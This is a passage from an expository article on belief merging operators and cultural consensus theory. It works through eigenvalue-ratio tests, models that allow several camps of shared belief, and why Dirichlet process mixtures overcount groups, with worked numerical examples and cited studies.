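Schwind and Marquis therefore drop IC8 as well, and propose operators that can draw stronger conclusions. A Pareto operator discards a world only if another permitted world is at least as close to every member and closer to at least one. In their example, three travellers disagree about a Paris station. Alice thinks it is north and west of the centre. Bob thinks it is in the south and more than half an hour from the airport. Charlie thinks it is in the north and within half an hour of the airport. The sum operator returns Alice's view, which contradicts Bob's. The Pareto operator, using the Hamming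 distance, concludes that the station is in the west, and that it is not both in the south and within half an hour of the airport. All three can accept this, and Bob and Charlie learn from Alice that the station is in the west, which neither disputes.

The same operator doesn't help the council, because it returns all eight worlds. Moving from 111 towards 000 always brings a world closer to the opponents and further from the supporters, so no world is better than another for everyone. A Pareto operator that counts any difference as a distance of 1 does better. It returns "111 or 000", because it counts a world that partly matches a group's view as no closer than one that doesn't match at all. If the council also agreed unanimously on a fourth statement, such as that the bypass will be noisy, the result would include it.

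### Quotas and repeated merging

A group can keep any world that enough members accept, instead of giving every member a veto. Everaere and colleagues call such rules quota operators and prove that members cannot gain by misreporting their beliefs, under three plausible measures of a member's satisfaction with the result. For the council, a quota of one or two gives "111 or 000", and a quota of three gives 111. With a quota of four, no world qualifies, so the result is a contradiction. The quota is an explicit threshold for how large a camp must be before its view appears in the result.

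| Operator | Any combination possible | Statements stand or fall together |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 111 | 111 |
| GMax | 110, 101 or 011 | 111 |
| Quota of three | 111 | 111 |
| Quota of two | 111 or 000 | 111 or 000 |
| Pareto, Hamming distance | any world | 111 or 000 |
| Pareto, any difference counts as 1 | 111 or 000 | 111 or 000 |

A group might also hope to reach agreement by merging its members' beliefs, letting them revise those beliefs in light of the result, and merging again. Gauwin, Konieczny and Marquis (2007), in *Conciliation through Iterated Belief Merging*, studied sceptical members, who give priority to their own beliefs, and credulous members, who give priority to the group's. They proved that sceptical members reach a consensus only if their beliefs were compatible at the start. If the council's members were sceptical, they would never change their beliefs, since each allows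 only one world.

Credulous members can reach a consensus, but what they agree on depends on the operator. With the sum operator, all five council members end up believing that all three statements are true (111). With GMax, they all end up believing that exactly two of the statements are true, a view that none of them began with.

Repeated merging can also split a group into camps. In one of Gauwin and colleagues' examples, four credulous people each start with beliefs that allow three or four of the eight worlds. After two rounds of merging with the sum operator, two of them are certain of world 001 and the other two are certain of world 100, and further rounds don't change their beliefs.

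### Does merging find the truth?

So far, the aim has been to represent what the members believe. *The Epistemic View of Belief Merging* (2010), by the same three researchers as *Disjunctive Merging*, distinguishes this aim from discovering which world is the real one. The second aim makes sense for beliefs but not for goals, because there is no "true goal" to discover.

The paper proves a jury theorem for people who may allow several worlds. If people judge independently, all have the same chance of allowing any given world, and are more likely to allow the true world than any false one, then as the group grows, the world allowed by the most people is almost certain to be the true one. This holds even when each person allows many worlds. In simulations with 128 worlds, people allowed the true world 90% of the time. When they also allowed each false world 60% of the time, 40 people were enough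 to identify the truth in more than 90% of trials. When they allowed each false world 85% of the time, it took 800 people.

The sum operator with the Hamming distance does not always find the truth under these conditions. Suppose that the truth is 000 and that each person names a single world. If 24% of people name 000 and 19% name each of 110, 101, 011 and 111, the true world is the most popular answer, but for each of the three statements, 57% of people think it is true. The operator therefore picks 111, which has the smallest total distance, and a larger group makes this error more certain.

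The Hamming distance can still be a good choice. Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis (2020), in *Belief Merging Operators as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, examine which operator gives the best guess of the truth for a given pattern of error. If people are more likely to allow worlds that differ from the truth on fewer statements, as when noisy sensors each misread some values, the sum operator with the Hamming distance gives the best guess. If people are equally likely to misjudge any world, the best guess is the world that most of them accept. In simulations with ten statements (1,024 worlds) and little noise, about 30 people were enough to identify the truth more than 90% of the time.

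Everaere and colleagues also prove that if members' errors are independent, any operator that always gives the best guess must satisfy IC6. Together with Schwind and Marquis's proof, this means that no operator satisfying IC2 can both respect the consensus postulate and always give the best guess from independent witnesses. An operator that treats a minority as noise must eventually drop the minority's view. The case for 111 therefore depends on whether the five council members are independent witnesses. If the supporters all rely on one consultant's report and the opponents on another, counting members gives the council no more guidance than it gave the builders.

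People can also disagree because each has seen a different part of the evidence. Gierasimczuk and Skafte (2026), in *Truth-Tracking by Belief Merge*, study groups whose members start with the same plausibility ranking of possible worlds. The members receive true observations that are complete only when combined. If each member rules out the worlds that their evidence excludes, and the group keeps the worlds that nobody has ruled out, the group finds the truth whenever a single person with all the evidence would.

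Merging can fail if members who rule out a world only move it down their rankings. Suppose that two people start out thinking world *t* more plausible than world *s*, and that *s* is the real one. One of them sees evidence that could occur only in *s*, and now ranks *s* first. The other doesn't see it and still ranks *t* first. If the group keeps only the rankings they share, it has no opinion between *s* and *t*. If a third person also hasn't seen the evidence and ranks *t* first, a majority vote favours *t*, although the group's combined information is enough to identify *s*.

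Striking out worlds works when every observation is true, because then nobody strikes out the real world. On the council, the supporters have struck out every world except 111 and the opponents every world except 000. No world is left, so at least one camp must have struck out the real one.

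## How can the number of consensuses be read from the answers?

The two camps on the bypass council were easy to see because the members of each held identical views. Real respondents forget, guess and misread questions, so people who share a consensus still answer differently, and people who don't share one sometimes agree by luck. Asking the same people many questions on one subject helps separate shared beliefs from luck, because lucky matches average out over a long list.

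Anthropologists developed the standard method, cultural consensus theory, because they often have to question a community without knowing which answers its members consider correct. Bernard's *Cultural consensus analysis* compares the method to recovering a test's lost answer key from the answers of people who know the subject.

### Marking a test without the key

Two tennis players will agree about the rules of tennis more often than two people who have never played. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) modelled this in *Culture as Consensus*. Each question has $L$ possible answers, one of which is correct in the community. Person $i$ knows the correct answer with probability $D_i$, their competence, and otherwise picks one of the $L$ answers at random. The chance of a correct answer is therefore $D_i+(1-D_i)/L$. On a true/false test, someone with a competence of 0.7 gets 85% right on average.

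Now take two people. Both know the answer with probability $D_iD_j$, and then they match. In every other case at least one of them is guessing, and a guess matches whatever the other person says with probability $1/L$. So

$$\Pr(\text{match})=D_iD_j+\frac{1-D_iD_j}{L}.$$

Write $M_{ij}$ for the share of questions on which the two actually match. Replacing the probability with this share and rearranging gives

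$$D_iD_j\approx\frac{L\,M_{ij}-1}{L-1}.$$

The agreement between two people, corrected for guessing, equals the product of their competences and can be calculated without the answer key. For true/false questions, the corrected agreement is $2M_{ij}-1$, where $M_{ij}$ is the proportion of questions on which the two people give the same answer. People who match half the time, as two coin-tossers would on average, get 0.

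One pair gives a product but not the two competences in it. Three people are enough. Romney and colleagues gave 41 students 40 true/false questions of general knowledge, and three of these students matched each other on 27, 25 and 34 questions. Their corrected agreements are 0.35, 0.25 and 0.70, so

$$D_1D_2=0.35,\qquad D_1D_3=0.25,\qquad D_2D_3=0.70.$$

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third gives $D_1^2=0.125$, so $D_1\approx0.35$. The same method gives $D_2\approx0.99$ and $D_3\approx0.71$. The students' real scores, corrected for guessing, were 0.35, 0.80 and 0.80.

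A larger group provides more equations than unknowns. The 41 students form 820 pairs, and because of sampling error, no set of competences fits all 820 products exactly. The method therefore picks the set with the smallest squared errors. The resulting competences correlated at 0.93 with the students' real scores.

The competences then serve as weights for working out the key. On a true/false question, each person's vote counts

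$$\ln\frac{1+D_i}{1-D_i},$$

which is the logarithm of the odds that the person is right. A competence of 0.8 gives a weight of 2.2 and a competence of 0.2 gives 0.41, so one well-informed person outvotes five poorly informed ones. For the 41 students, this recovered the correct answer to 39 of the 40 questions. Four of them, including two who knew little, were enough to recover 37. Romney and colleagues calculated that nine people with an average competence of 0.7 have at least a 95% chance of settling any given question with 99% confidence.

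The estimates of individual competence are less trustworthy than the answer key. *Competence, Agreement, and Luck* (2013) points out that people who know equally much will still receive different estimates, sometimes very different ones, and offers a significance test for whether the differences are real.

### One key leaves one pattern

Suppose three people share a key and have competences of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. Putting the product for each pair into a table gives

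| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| Person 2 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Person 3 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.09 |

The second row is two-thirds of the first, and the third row is one-third of it. A single list of three competences reproduces all nine entries. The diagonal entries are the squares of the competences. The fitting procedure has to infer them from the other entries, because people always match themselves.

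Factor analysis breaks any such table into patterns. A pattern is a list of weights, one per person, and multiplying the weights in pairs produces a table. The analysis first finds the pattern that reproduces as much of the original table as possible, then the pattern that reproduces as much as possible of what is left, and so on. A pattern's eigenvalue, the sum of its squared weights, measures its size. Here the largest eigenvalue is $0.81+0.36+0.09=1.26$ and the others are zero.

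Oravecz, Faust and Batchelder (2014), in *An Extended Cultural Consensus Theory Model to Account for Cognitive Processes*, trace the idea to the psychologist Charles Spearman, who noticed in 1904 that correlations between intelligence tests follow the same multiplication rule. He took this as a sign that the tests measure one underlying ability. In consensus theory, people replace the tests and the shared key replaces the ability.

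With real answers, the remaining eigenvalues are not zero, because chance also produces small patterns. The five largest for the 41 students were 13.95, 2.71, 2.28, 2.06 and 1.96. The students' estimated competences had a mean of 0.54 and a standard deviation of 0.17, so the sum of their squares is about $41\times(0.54^2+0.17^2)\approx13.1$, which accounts for nearly all of the first eigenvalue. The others are small and shrink slowly, as eigenvalues produced by chance do. A scree plot shows the eigenvalues from largest to smallest, and the number of points above its slowly falling tail is an estimate of the number of keys.

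Romney and colleagues asked for a first pattern several times the size of the next, with positive weights for everybody. Later users settled on a threshold of 3 for the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the second largest. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) calls this a heuristic check. It reports ratios from 2.62 to 10.26 for eight sets of answers to questions about state capitals, trivia, art and skin lesions. Four of the eight are below 3, but the consensus model worked well on those too, so a ratio slightly below 3 is weak evidence of a second answer key. The ratio can also be low because people know little about the subject, which makes their shared pattern faint and close in size to the chance patterns.

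Romney and colleagues also analysed how 24 people in a Guatemalan town sorted 27 diseases, with much clearer results. On whether each disease was contagious, the first pattern accounted for 69% of the variance and the next for 8%, with an average competence of 0.82. On whether the diseases needed "hot" or "cold" remedies, a distinction in Latin American folk medicine, the first two patterns accounted for 23% and 20%, and 11 of the 23 people who answered had negative weights on the first pattern. Romney and colleagues concluded that the group had no coherent shared beliefs about hot and cold remedies.

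### What happens to the table with several keys

A low ratio could mean that everybody has a private opinion or that there are two or more well-organised camps. Anders, Oravecz and Batchelder (2014), in *Cultural consensus theory for continuous responses*, derive a formula that covers camps. It applies to answers on a continuous scale, such as how important exercise is for health. Write $X_i$ for person $i$'s answers to the whole list of questions and $T_{c(i)}$ for the key of that person's camp. Then the correlation between any two people is

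$$\rho(X_i,X_j)=\rho(X_i,T_{c(i)})\;\rho(X_j,T_{c(j)})\;\rho(T_{c(i)},T_{c(j)}).$$

The correlation between two people's answers is the product of three correlations: the first person's with his or her own key, the second person's with his or hers, and the one between the two keys. The first two play the part of competence. An answer is the key plus an error. A person's habits in using the scale may shift or stretch the answers, but that doesn't change their correlations. If different people's errors are independent, two people's answers vary together only because of the relation between their keys.

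Within a camp the last factor, the correlation between the two people's keys, is 1, so the correlation between their answers is the product of their competences. If each person correlates at 0.8 with their own key, two people in the same camp correlate at 0.64. The correlation falls to 0.32 if they belong to different camps whose keys correlate at 0.5.

The same rule holds for true/false questions if we use corrected agreement. If two keys give the same answer to a share $q$ of the questions, their corrected agreement is $2q-1$. Keys that agree on half the questions are therefore unrelated, and keys that agree on three-quarters have a correlation of 0.5.

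This may explain the Guatemalan results. In *Cultural Mixture Modeling*, Mueller and Veinott (2008) re-analysed the data with a model that allows several keys. They found two groups that agreed on the remedy for about half of the diseases and held opposite views on the rest, so the groups' keys are almost unrelated. Two groups of similar size with unrelated keys should produce two patterns of similar size, such as 23% and 20%.

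### When the ratio misses a second camp

To find how different two camps must be before the ratio drops below 3, assume that everyone has the same competence $D$, that there are enough questions to make chance negligible, and that the diagonal of the table holds the shared variance $D^2$.

Take $N$ people in two equal camps whose keys correlate at $r$, where $r$ is positive. Entries within a camp are $D^2$ and entries between camps are $rD^2$. The table then contains exactly two patterns. One gives everybody the same weight and records what the camps have in common. Its eigenvalue is the total of any row:

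$$\frac N2D^2+\frac N2rD^2=\frac{ND^2(1+r)}{2}.$$

The other pattern gives one camp positive weights and the other camp negative weights. The entries between camps now count against those within a camp, so its eigenvalue is $ND^2(1-r)/2$. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\text{ratio}=\frac{1+r}{1-r}.$$

Group size and competence cancel out of the ratio, which reaches 3 at $r=0.5$. Two equal camps that give opposite answers to 10 of 40 questions therefore meet the standard for a single consensus.

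If two subgroups have unrelated answer keys, the table splits into two blocks, and each block's eigenvalue is proportional to the number of people in it. An 80 to 20 division gives a ratio of 4. The ratio meets the threshold of 3 whenever the minority is a quarter of the group or less, even though the two subgroups' beliefs are unrelated.

In general, if a share $p$ of the people belong to one camp,

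$$\text{ratio}=\frac{1+s}{1-s},\qquad s=\sqrt{1-4p(1-p)(1-r^2)}.$$

This gives the following ratios:

| Correlation between keys | 50–50 | 60–40 | 70–30 | 80–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 4.0 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 4.7 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| 0.7 | 5.7 | 6.0 | 7.2 | 10.2 |

Real data will usually give somewhat lower figures, because chance agreement enlarges the smaller pattern by a greater proportion. The rule can therefore misclassify a group with one key if noise pushes its figure below 3. It can also misclassify a group with two keys, whose figure can stay above 3 if the keys are related or if many more people hold one than the other.

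Anders and colleagues also warn in a footnote, without giving figures, that there may be fewer large eigenvalues than cultures if the cultures' keys are highly correlated or if the additional cultures are small. For example, the model they chose for their survey of 66 people's beliefs about healthy living has three camps, of 39, 14 and 13 people, whose keys correlate at between 0.56 and 0.68. Under the assumptions above, and with every pair of keys correlated at 0.62, camps of these sizes would give a ratio of about 6, twice the threshold.

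Missing a camp also distorts the other results. Suppose everyone has a competence of 0.8, the camps divide 80 to 20, and their keys correlate at 0.5. The one-key method then estimates competence at 0.79 for members of the majority and 0.48 for members of the minority, although both know their own camp's answers equally well. Each minority member's vote counts for about half as much as a majority member's in estimating the key. If the keys are unrelated, the minority's estimated competence is zero, as if its members had guessed every answer.

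With two equal camps, everyone's competence is estimated at 0.69, so no individual stands out. The estimated key is right for both camps where their keys agree. On disputed questions, it follows whichever answer happened to get more votes in the sample, so the complete key may match neither camp's.

### Camps that contradict each other

The general formula uses the square of the correlation between the keys, so camps with opposed beliefs can also produce a high ratio of the first pattern to the second. Mueller and Veinott found an extreme case in 19 US Senate votes from 2005 and 2006 that the trade union federation AFL-CIO had selected as important to its members. The first pattern was 25 times the size of the second, a ratio that two equal camps would produce if their keys correlated at about −0.92.

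More than half of the senators had negative weights on that pattern. One party's votes were enough to predict the other's, so a single list of weights reproduced nearly the whole table, with opposite signs for the two parties. Romney and colleagues therefore required positive weights as well as a dominant first pattern. Checking the signs detects opposed camps, but it doesn't help with the cases in the table above, because camps whose answer keys correlate positively all get positive weights.

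Analysts can skip the sign check without noticing. In *Carefully Considering Culture*, Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) applied consensus theory to answers from ten countries in the World Values Survey, an international study of beliefs and values, and compared them with the answers of AI language models. Their competence score is the absolute value of each respondent's weight, which removes the sign. That score would make Democrats and Republicans in the Senate look like competent members of one culture.

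### Checking the fit

Marking everyone's answers against the estimated key and comparing who got which questions wrong is a better test than the ratio alone. Romney and colleagues note that if there is only one key, the correlations between people should be high for the raw answers and close to zero for the marks, since the key was the only thing the answers had in common. A hidden camp shows up as a group of people who are all marked wrong on the same questions.

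*Analyzing Cultural Consensus with Proportional Reduction in Error (PRE)* (Lacy and Snodgrass, 2016) proposes measuring how much better the estimated key and competences predict each person's answers than guessing does. This is easier to interpret than an eigenvalue ratio, but an overall score can also hide a camp. If two equal camps disagree on ten of 40 questions and everyone has a competence of 0.8, the estimated key predicts 90% of the answers to the 30 agreed questions and 50% of the answers to the disputed ones, or 80% overall. The overall score looks good, but breaking it down by question reveals the disagreement.

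### What the method assumes

The 1986 model assumes that everyone in the sample has the same answer key, that people answer independently once the key is fixed, and that each person's competence is the same for every question. In simulations, Romney and colleagues found that the method tolerated fairly large differences in difficulty between questions. The questions must still belong to one subject, since someone who knows a lot about sailing may know nothing about tennis. They must also concern shared beliefs, not personal preferences.

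The correction for guessing also assumes that people guess without favouring any answer. Two people who know nothing and tick "true" every time will match on every question, so the formula will give them perfect agreement. Using the covariance of their answers instead of the proportion of matches avoids this, because someone who always gives the same answer has zero covariance with everyone.

Independence is harder to secure. If everyone relies on one source, like the builders' inspection report, the table shows one very strong pattern, and the estimated key is whatever that source contains. In *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement*, Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues (2026) built a panel for each of 20 countries by having one language model answer as four personas, three for different age groups and one for the country as a whole. The consensus test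 found a single coherent structure in every panel. But all four sets of answers came from the same model, and Dao-Sy and colleagues acknowledge that treating them as independent is a simplification. A panel of four is also too small for the ratio to be very informative, because it would stay at 3 or above even if one member had an entirely unrelated key.

### Agreement is not truth

Competence measures how closely a person's answers follow the camp's key, so its accuracy depends on the key's. Pothugunta and Lalor found that some language models scored higher than the human respondents on certain subjects. They warn that the higher scores mean only that the models' answers were closer to the majority's, not that the models had better cultural knowledge.

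On questions with an objective answer, weighting by competence can still correct a popular mistake. Suppose 60 people with a competence of 0.2 think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 40 people with a competence of 0.5 say it isn't. The votes for Philadelphia weigh about 24 in total and the votes against it about 44, so the answer key is correct. This works because the people who know about Harrisburg also tend to agree about other capitals. If the best-informed people share the mistake, the weights reinforce it.

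Oravecz and colleagues, who applied the theory to surveys of what Americans know about science and ageing, say that it finds the social consensus "regardless of whether that consensus is actually true". The 41 students' answer key was wrong on only one question, on whether an actor called Burton had played Spartacus in the film. Kirk Douglas played him, but most of the students thought it was Burton, and the method rated that answer as almost certain.

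## What do models that allow several consensuses find?

An agreement table can suggest that a group has more than one answer key, but it doesn't show who holds which key. Some versions of cultural consensus theory estimate the keys and who holds them together. These models nearly always divide respondents into several camps, and it is hard to tell how much of that division comes from the respondents and how much from the model's assumptions.

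### From a camp's key to one person's answer

The Continuous Response Model, which Anders and colleagues published in 2014, is for answers on a sliding scale from 0 to 1. It first converts each answer to log-odds, so that 0.5 becomes 0, 0.9 becomes 2.2, and the scale has no ends. It then assumes that people arrive at an answer in three steps:

1. Person $i$ belongs to exactly one camp, $c(i)$, and that camp's key has a value $T_{c(i)k}$ for question $k$.
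2. The person forms a noisy impression of that value, $Y_{ik}=T_{c(i)k}+\varepsilon_{ik}$. The error $\varepsilon_{ik}$ follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma_{ik}=E_i\lambda_k$, where $E_i$ depends on the person and $\lambda_k$ on how hard the question is for that camp.
3. The person reports $X_{ik}=a_iY_{ik}+b_i$. The stretch $a_i$ is above 1 for people who like the ends of the scale and below 1 for people who bunch their answers together. The shift $b_i$ moves all of a person's answers up or down.

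Anders and colleagues describe someone judging the danger of eating three kinds of Pacific fish after the Fukushima nuclear accident. Suppose the danger values in the camp's key are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8. This person has a stretch of 0.75 and a shift of 1.5, so they think every fish is dangerous and see little difference between them. In log-odds, the key's values are −2.20, −0.85 and 1.39. Multiplying by 0.75 and adding 1.5 gives −0.15, 0.86 and 2.54, so apart from random error the person will answer 46%, 70% and 93%. These answers are far from the key, but the model can still place the person in the right camp because it estimates the stretch and shift from all of their answers.

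The two main papers in this area define competence in opposite ways. Anders and colleagues call $E_i$ competence, but $E_i$ multiplies the error, so the people with the highest values know the key least well. Gürkan and Suchow divide by $E_i$ instead, writing $\sigma_{ik}=\lambda_k/E_i$, so a higher value means a smaller error. A competence of 2 in Anders and colleagues' 2014 paper corresponds to 0.5 in Gürkan and Suchow's.

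If everyone in a camp shifts their answers upwards by the same amount, the data look much as they would if every value in the camp's key were higher, so the answers alone aren't enough to separate the key from a shared habit. To separate them, Anders and colleagues assume that the average shift within each camp is zero. So if the model puts people who simply like the top of the scale into a camp of their own, their habit becomes part of that camp's estimated beliefs.

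### Choosing the number of camps by simulation

The analyst has to set the number of camps before fitting the 2014 model. The analyst fits it with one camp, then two, then three, and uses each fitted model to generate 500 artificial sets of answers. If a fitted model is about right, its artificial answers should resemble the real ones. Anders and colleagues compare the eigenvalues of the real and artificial agreement tables by eye, because each sufficiently distinct camp adds a large eigenvalue. They choose the smallest number of camps that reproduces the real pattern.

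They also check whether some questions are harder than others. They calculate how much people's answers to each question vary, then how much those variances differ between questions. If the variances differ more in the real data than in the artificial data, the model needs a separate difficulty for each question. A third guide is the deviance information criterion (DIC), which measures how poorly the model fits and adds a penalty for complexity, so a lower score is better.

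Anders and colleagues tested the procedure on simulated data from three camps of 20 people answering 30 questions. The one-camp model reproduced only the largest eigenvalue, and the two-camp model only the largest two. The three- and four-camp models both reproduced the whole pattern of eigenvalues, but the four-camp model left one camp empty. The three-camp model put all 60 people in the right camp. In other trials, the model could recover camps of six people who had answered 30 questions. However, the data came from the same model, which draws each camp's answer key independently, so the keys would have had little in common, whereas real camps often agree on most things.

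### Students' forecasts and health beliefs

Anders and colleagues also used the model on two surveys of their own. In one, 18 students at the University of California, Irvine, gave probabilities for 30 future events. The table had one large eigenvalue followed by a sharp drop, and the one-camp model passed both checks. The students rated a world war, and a cure for HIV or Alzheimer's disease by 2016, as the least likely events, and a widening gap between rich and poor as among the most likely. Their answers were among the closest to the consensus on whether the government would restrict firearms (58%) and among the most scattered on whether it would recognise same-sex marriage (69%). The model could easily have missed a camp of two or three people in a group of only 18.

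The other survey, on healthy living, produced camps of 39, 14 and 13 people. The respondents, who had followed an online link, rated how important 30 habits are for good health. The largest camp rates most habits as less important than the other two do, and puts little weight on avoiding genetically modified food or on "detoxifying" the body. The camp of 14 is the most health-conscious, strongly favours avoiding genetically modified food and is more opposed to animal products. The camp of 13 also wants to avoid genetically modified food but regards animal products as healthy. The three camps' keys still have a good deal in common. The largest camp gave its highest ratings to not smoking, exercising and eating fruit and vegetables.

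The evidence for more than one camp is fairly good, because the one-camp model failed the eigenvalue check and had a DIC of 9044. The evidence for three camps rather than two is weak. The two-camp model with equally hard questions had a DIC of 9001.2, against 8996.0 for three camps. It passed the eigenvalue check and failed only the check on how the variances differ between questions. A two-camp model with varying difficulty passed the variance check, but its DIC was much worse (9447) and it consistently underestimated the second eigenvalue. Anders and colleagues acknowledge that the third eigenvalue is very small and not much larger than those after it.

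### Letting the data set the number

Gürkan and Suchow's 2023 model, infinite deep latent construct cultural consensus theory, modifies the 2014 model to estimate the number of camps along with the other parameters. The change also lets it predict a camp's answer to a question that nobody has been asked.

The model uses a Dirichlet process for the number of camps, which works like breaking a stick of length 1. A random fraction is broken off, and its length is the chance that a person belongs to the first camp. A random fraction of what is left gives the chance for the second camp, and so on forever. The concentration parameter $\alpha$ controls the size of the pieces. The average fraction broken off is $1/(1+\alpha)$, so with $\alpha=1$ the pieces average a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on. There are infinitely many camps but finitely many people in a survey, so only some camps get any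 members. The model starts from this assumption, then uses the survey answers to change the sizes of the camps and empty some of them.

To predict new answers, they replace the key with a formula. In earlier models a key was just a list with one entry per question, so knowing that a camp considers kayaking risky told the model nothing about canoeing. Neural networks trained on text or images can turn a word, a joke or a face into an *embedding*, a list of several hundred numbers that is similar for similar things. If $\phi_k$ is the embedding of item $k$ and $\omega_v$ is a list of weights for camp $v$, the camp's answer is

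$$T_{vk}=\phi_k\cdot\omega_v,$$

the sum of the embedding's numbers, each multiplied by the camp's weight for it. The model learns the weights from the items that people have rated and can then apply them to any other item.

Gürkan and Suchow fitted this model to 40 datasets, covering the riskiness of technologies and activities, the healthiness of foods, the effectiveness of leaders, the funniness of jokes, and first impressions of computer-generated faces. In most cases, they held out about a fifth of the items for testing. The model's average $R^2$, the share of the variation in ratings that it accounts for, was 0.41, compared with 0.33 when it was restricted to one camp. Allowing several camps also reduced the average prediction error from 0.22 to 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. The original theory, which cannot predict ratings of unseen items, had an $R^2$ close to zero.

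No dataset was best described by a single consensus. The datasets averaged 4.8 camps, and in 23 of the 40, one camp contained at least half of the people. In the leadership data, the camps didn't clearly match the raters' demographics.

These results are less sweeping than they look, partly because 33 of the 40 datasets are different questions about the same set of faces. Some of the extra camps are also tiny. For judgements of a face's age, the model estimates two camps, but the published entropy (a measure of how evenly people are spread across camps) implies that all but about one rater in 300 are in the same camp. For whether a face looks Asian, it estimates six camps, with about 98% of raters in one. For jokes, the model with 12 camps had the same $R^2$ and prediction error as the model with one.

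For other questions, the extra camps improved predictions a lot. When people judged whether a face had long hair, $R^2$ rose from 0.26 to 0.55 and the error fell from 0.21 to 0.17, perhaps because raters disagree about what counts as long. Such improvements are stronger evidence of real differences between raters than the number of camps is.

### What happens when an assumption changes

Gürkan and Suchow also removed parts of the model one at a time and refitted it to the leadership data, in which 210 people rated how effective 293 individuals would be as leaders.

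| Version of the model | Camps | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 6 | 0.35 |
| Same stretch for everyone | 1 | 0.31 |
| Same shift for everyone | 2 | 0.25 |
| Same difficulty for every item | 8 | 0.24 |
| Same competence for everyone | 10 | 0.23 |

The number of camps ranges from one to ten for the same ratings. Even the full model's count isn't settled, since the paper's main results table gives seven camps for these data.

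The rise to ten is easy to understand. A model that can't treat careless raters as careless can fit their odd answers by adding camps. The fall to one is more surprising, because people who use the ends of the scale ought to look more distinct when the model can't adjust for that habit. Gürkan and Suchow suggest that adjusting for it may reveal group differences. They may be right, but the one-camp version accounts for nearly as much of the variation as the full model (0.31 against 0.35), so someone who had fitted only that version would have reported a consensus about leadership and had little reason to doubt it.

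They also describe a faster method for large surveys, whose result depends on a cut-off the analyst chooses. Everyone starts in one camp. Anyone whose answers correlate with the camp's key by less than the cut-off starts a new camp, each person then joins the camp whose key fits best, and the process repeats. Suppose there are two equal camps whose keys correlate at 0.6, and everyone's answers correlate at 0.7 with their own camp's key. Everyone's answers will then correlate at about 0.63 with the blended key of the whole group. The method therefore reports one consensus with a cut-off of 0.6 but splits the group with a cut-off of 0.65.

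### Why the count tends to be too high

A Dirichlet process is unreliable for counting groups. In *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency*, Miller and Harrison (2013) consider observations that all come from one bell curve, and a model that uses bell curves of exactly the right width, with $\alpha=1$. They prove that as the data accumulate, the model's probability that there is only one cluster approaches 0, when it should approach 1.

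The problem starts with the probabilities that the process assigns before any data are used. With $n$ people and $\alpha=1$, the probability that everyone shares a single camp is $1/n$. The probability that one person is separate and everyone else shares a camp is slightly higher, $1/(n-1)$, because any of the $n$ people could be the separate one. The data don't count heavily enough against these one-person splits to make up for this. Removing one person from a large camp hardly affects how well the camp's curve fits the rest, and the penalty for giving that person a separate curve doesn't grow with the size of the group. Miller and Harrison show that one-person splits alone keep the long-run probability of a single camp below about 74%. Splitting off two, three, four or more people adds further weight against a single camp, in proportion to 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The sum of these terms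 increases without limit as the group grows, so the probability of a single camp falls to zero.

*Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components* (Miller and Harrison, 2013) extended the result to a wide range of models, and *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* (2022) generalised it further.

The model's starting assumptions matter for Gürkan and Suchow's claim that no dataset had a single consensus. With $\alpha=1$, the probability of one camp among their 210 leadership raters is 1 in 210 before considering the ratings. The expected number of camps among $n$ raters is $1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1n$, which is about 5.9 for the leadership raters and 9.1 for the 5,000 people who rated jokes. The model found seven and 12. Gürkan and Suchow don't give a value for $\alpha$ in their list of the model's assumptions, so these figures are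 only a benchmark, but a model that had learned nothing about camps from the ratings could have produced similar counts. In other cases the ratings clearly did affect the count. For example, the expected number for the 149 laypeople who judged foods is 5.6, and the model found two.

Ascolani, Lijoi and colleagues (2022), in *Clustering consistency with Dirichlet process mixtures*, reply that Miller and Harrison's proof assumes a fixed $\alpha$, whereas analysts often estimate it from the data. They prove that when $\alpha$ is estimated, it can shrink towards zero and the estimated number of groups can converge on the true number. Their main theorem requires that the groups do not overlap and that errors have a maximum size. In consensus models, camps do overlap, and the errors follow a bell curve, so they have no maximum size.

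Chaumeny, van der Molen Moris and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components*, examined how much this overcount matters at ordinary sample sizes. In simulations and an application to gene data, the overcount was limited, and a careful summary of the results might correct it. The overcount became considerable when the model assumed the wrong shape for each group, although they thought the results were often still interpretable.

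Miller and Harrison recommend dropping the Dirichlet process and putting probabilities directly on the number of groups. This method also depends on the assumed shape of each group. It finds the right number if the shape is right, but *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components* (2020) proves that if the shape is even slightly wrong, the probability of any particular number of groups goes to zero as the data grow. The model keeps adding groups to correct the shape, as happened when Freeman and Dale fitted mixtures to lopsided samples with only one group.

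The newest work suggests a way to use these models without trusting their count of groups. Ascolani (2026), in *Posterior concentration and adaptation of the mixing measure in Dirichlet process mixtures*, studies data that come from a fixed number of groups, $K$. The number of clusters in the model still grows, roughly with the logarithm of the sample size, but the share of observations outside the $K$ largest clusters shrinks towards zero. We can therefore be more confident in a camp that holds a tenth of a large sample than in the total number of camps. This result also assumes that the model has the right shape for each group.

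None of these proofs is specifically about consensus models. In a consensus model, a person who leaves a camp needs a new answer key covering every question, and each additional answer makes the split less probable. Spurious one-person camps should therefore be rarer in a long questionnaire than in Miller and Harrison's example, where each person contributes one number. Assuming the wrong shape is probably the bigger worry for surveys.

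### Four American opinions about AI

In *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI*, Gürkan and Suchow (2024) applied this approach to a national survey about artificial intelligence. The polling company Morning Consult had surveyed 2,105 American adults in September 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT. Respondents used a four-point scale to answer 62 questions about how much they worried about possible harms, how likely various benefits were, which uses were responsible, how well regulated AI was, and whom they trusted to regulate it. Gürkan and Suchow used a Dirichlet process to set the number of camps but left out the embeddings.

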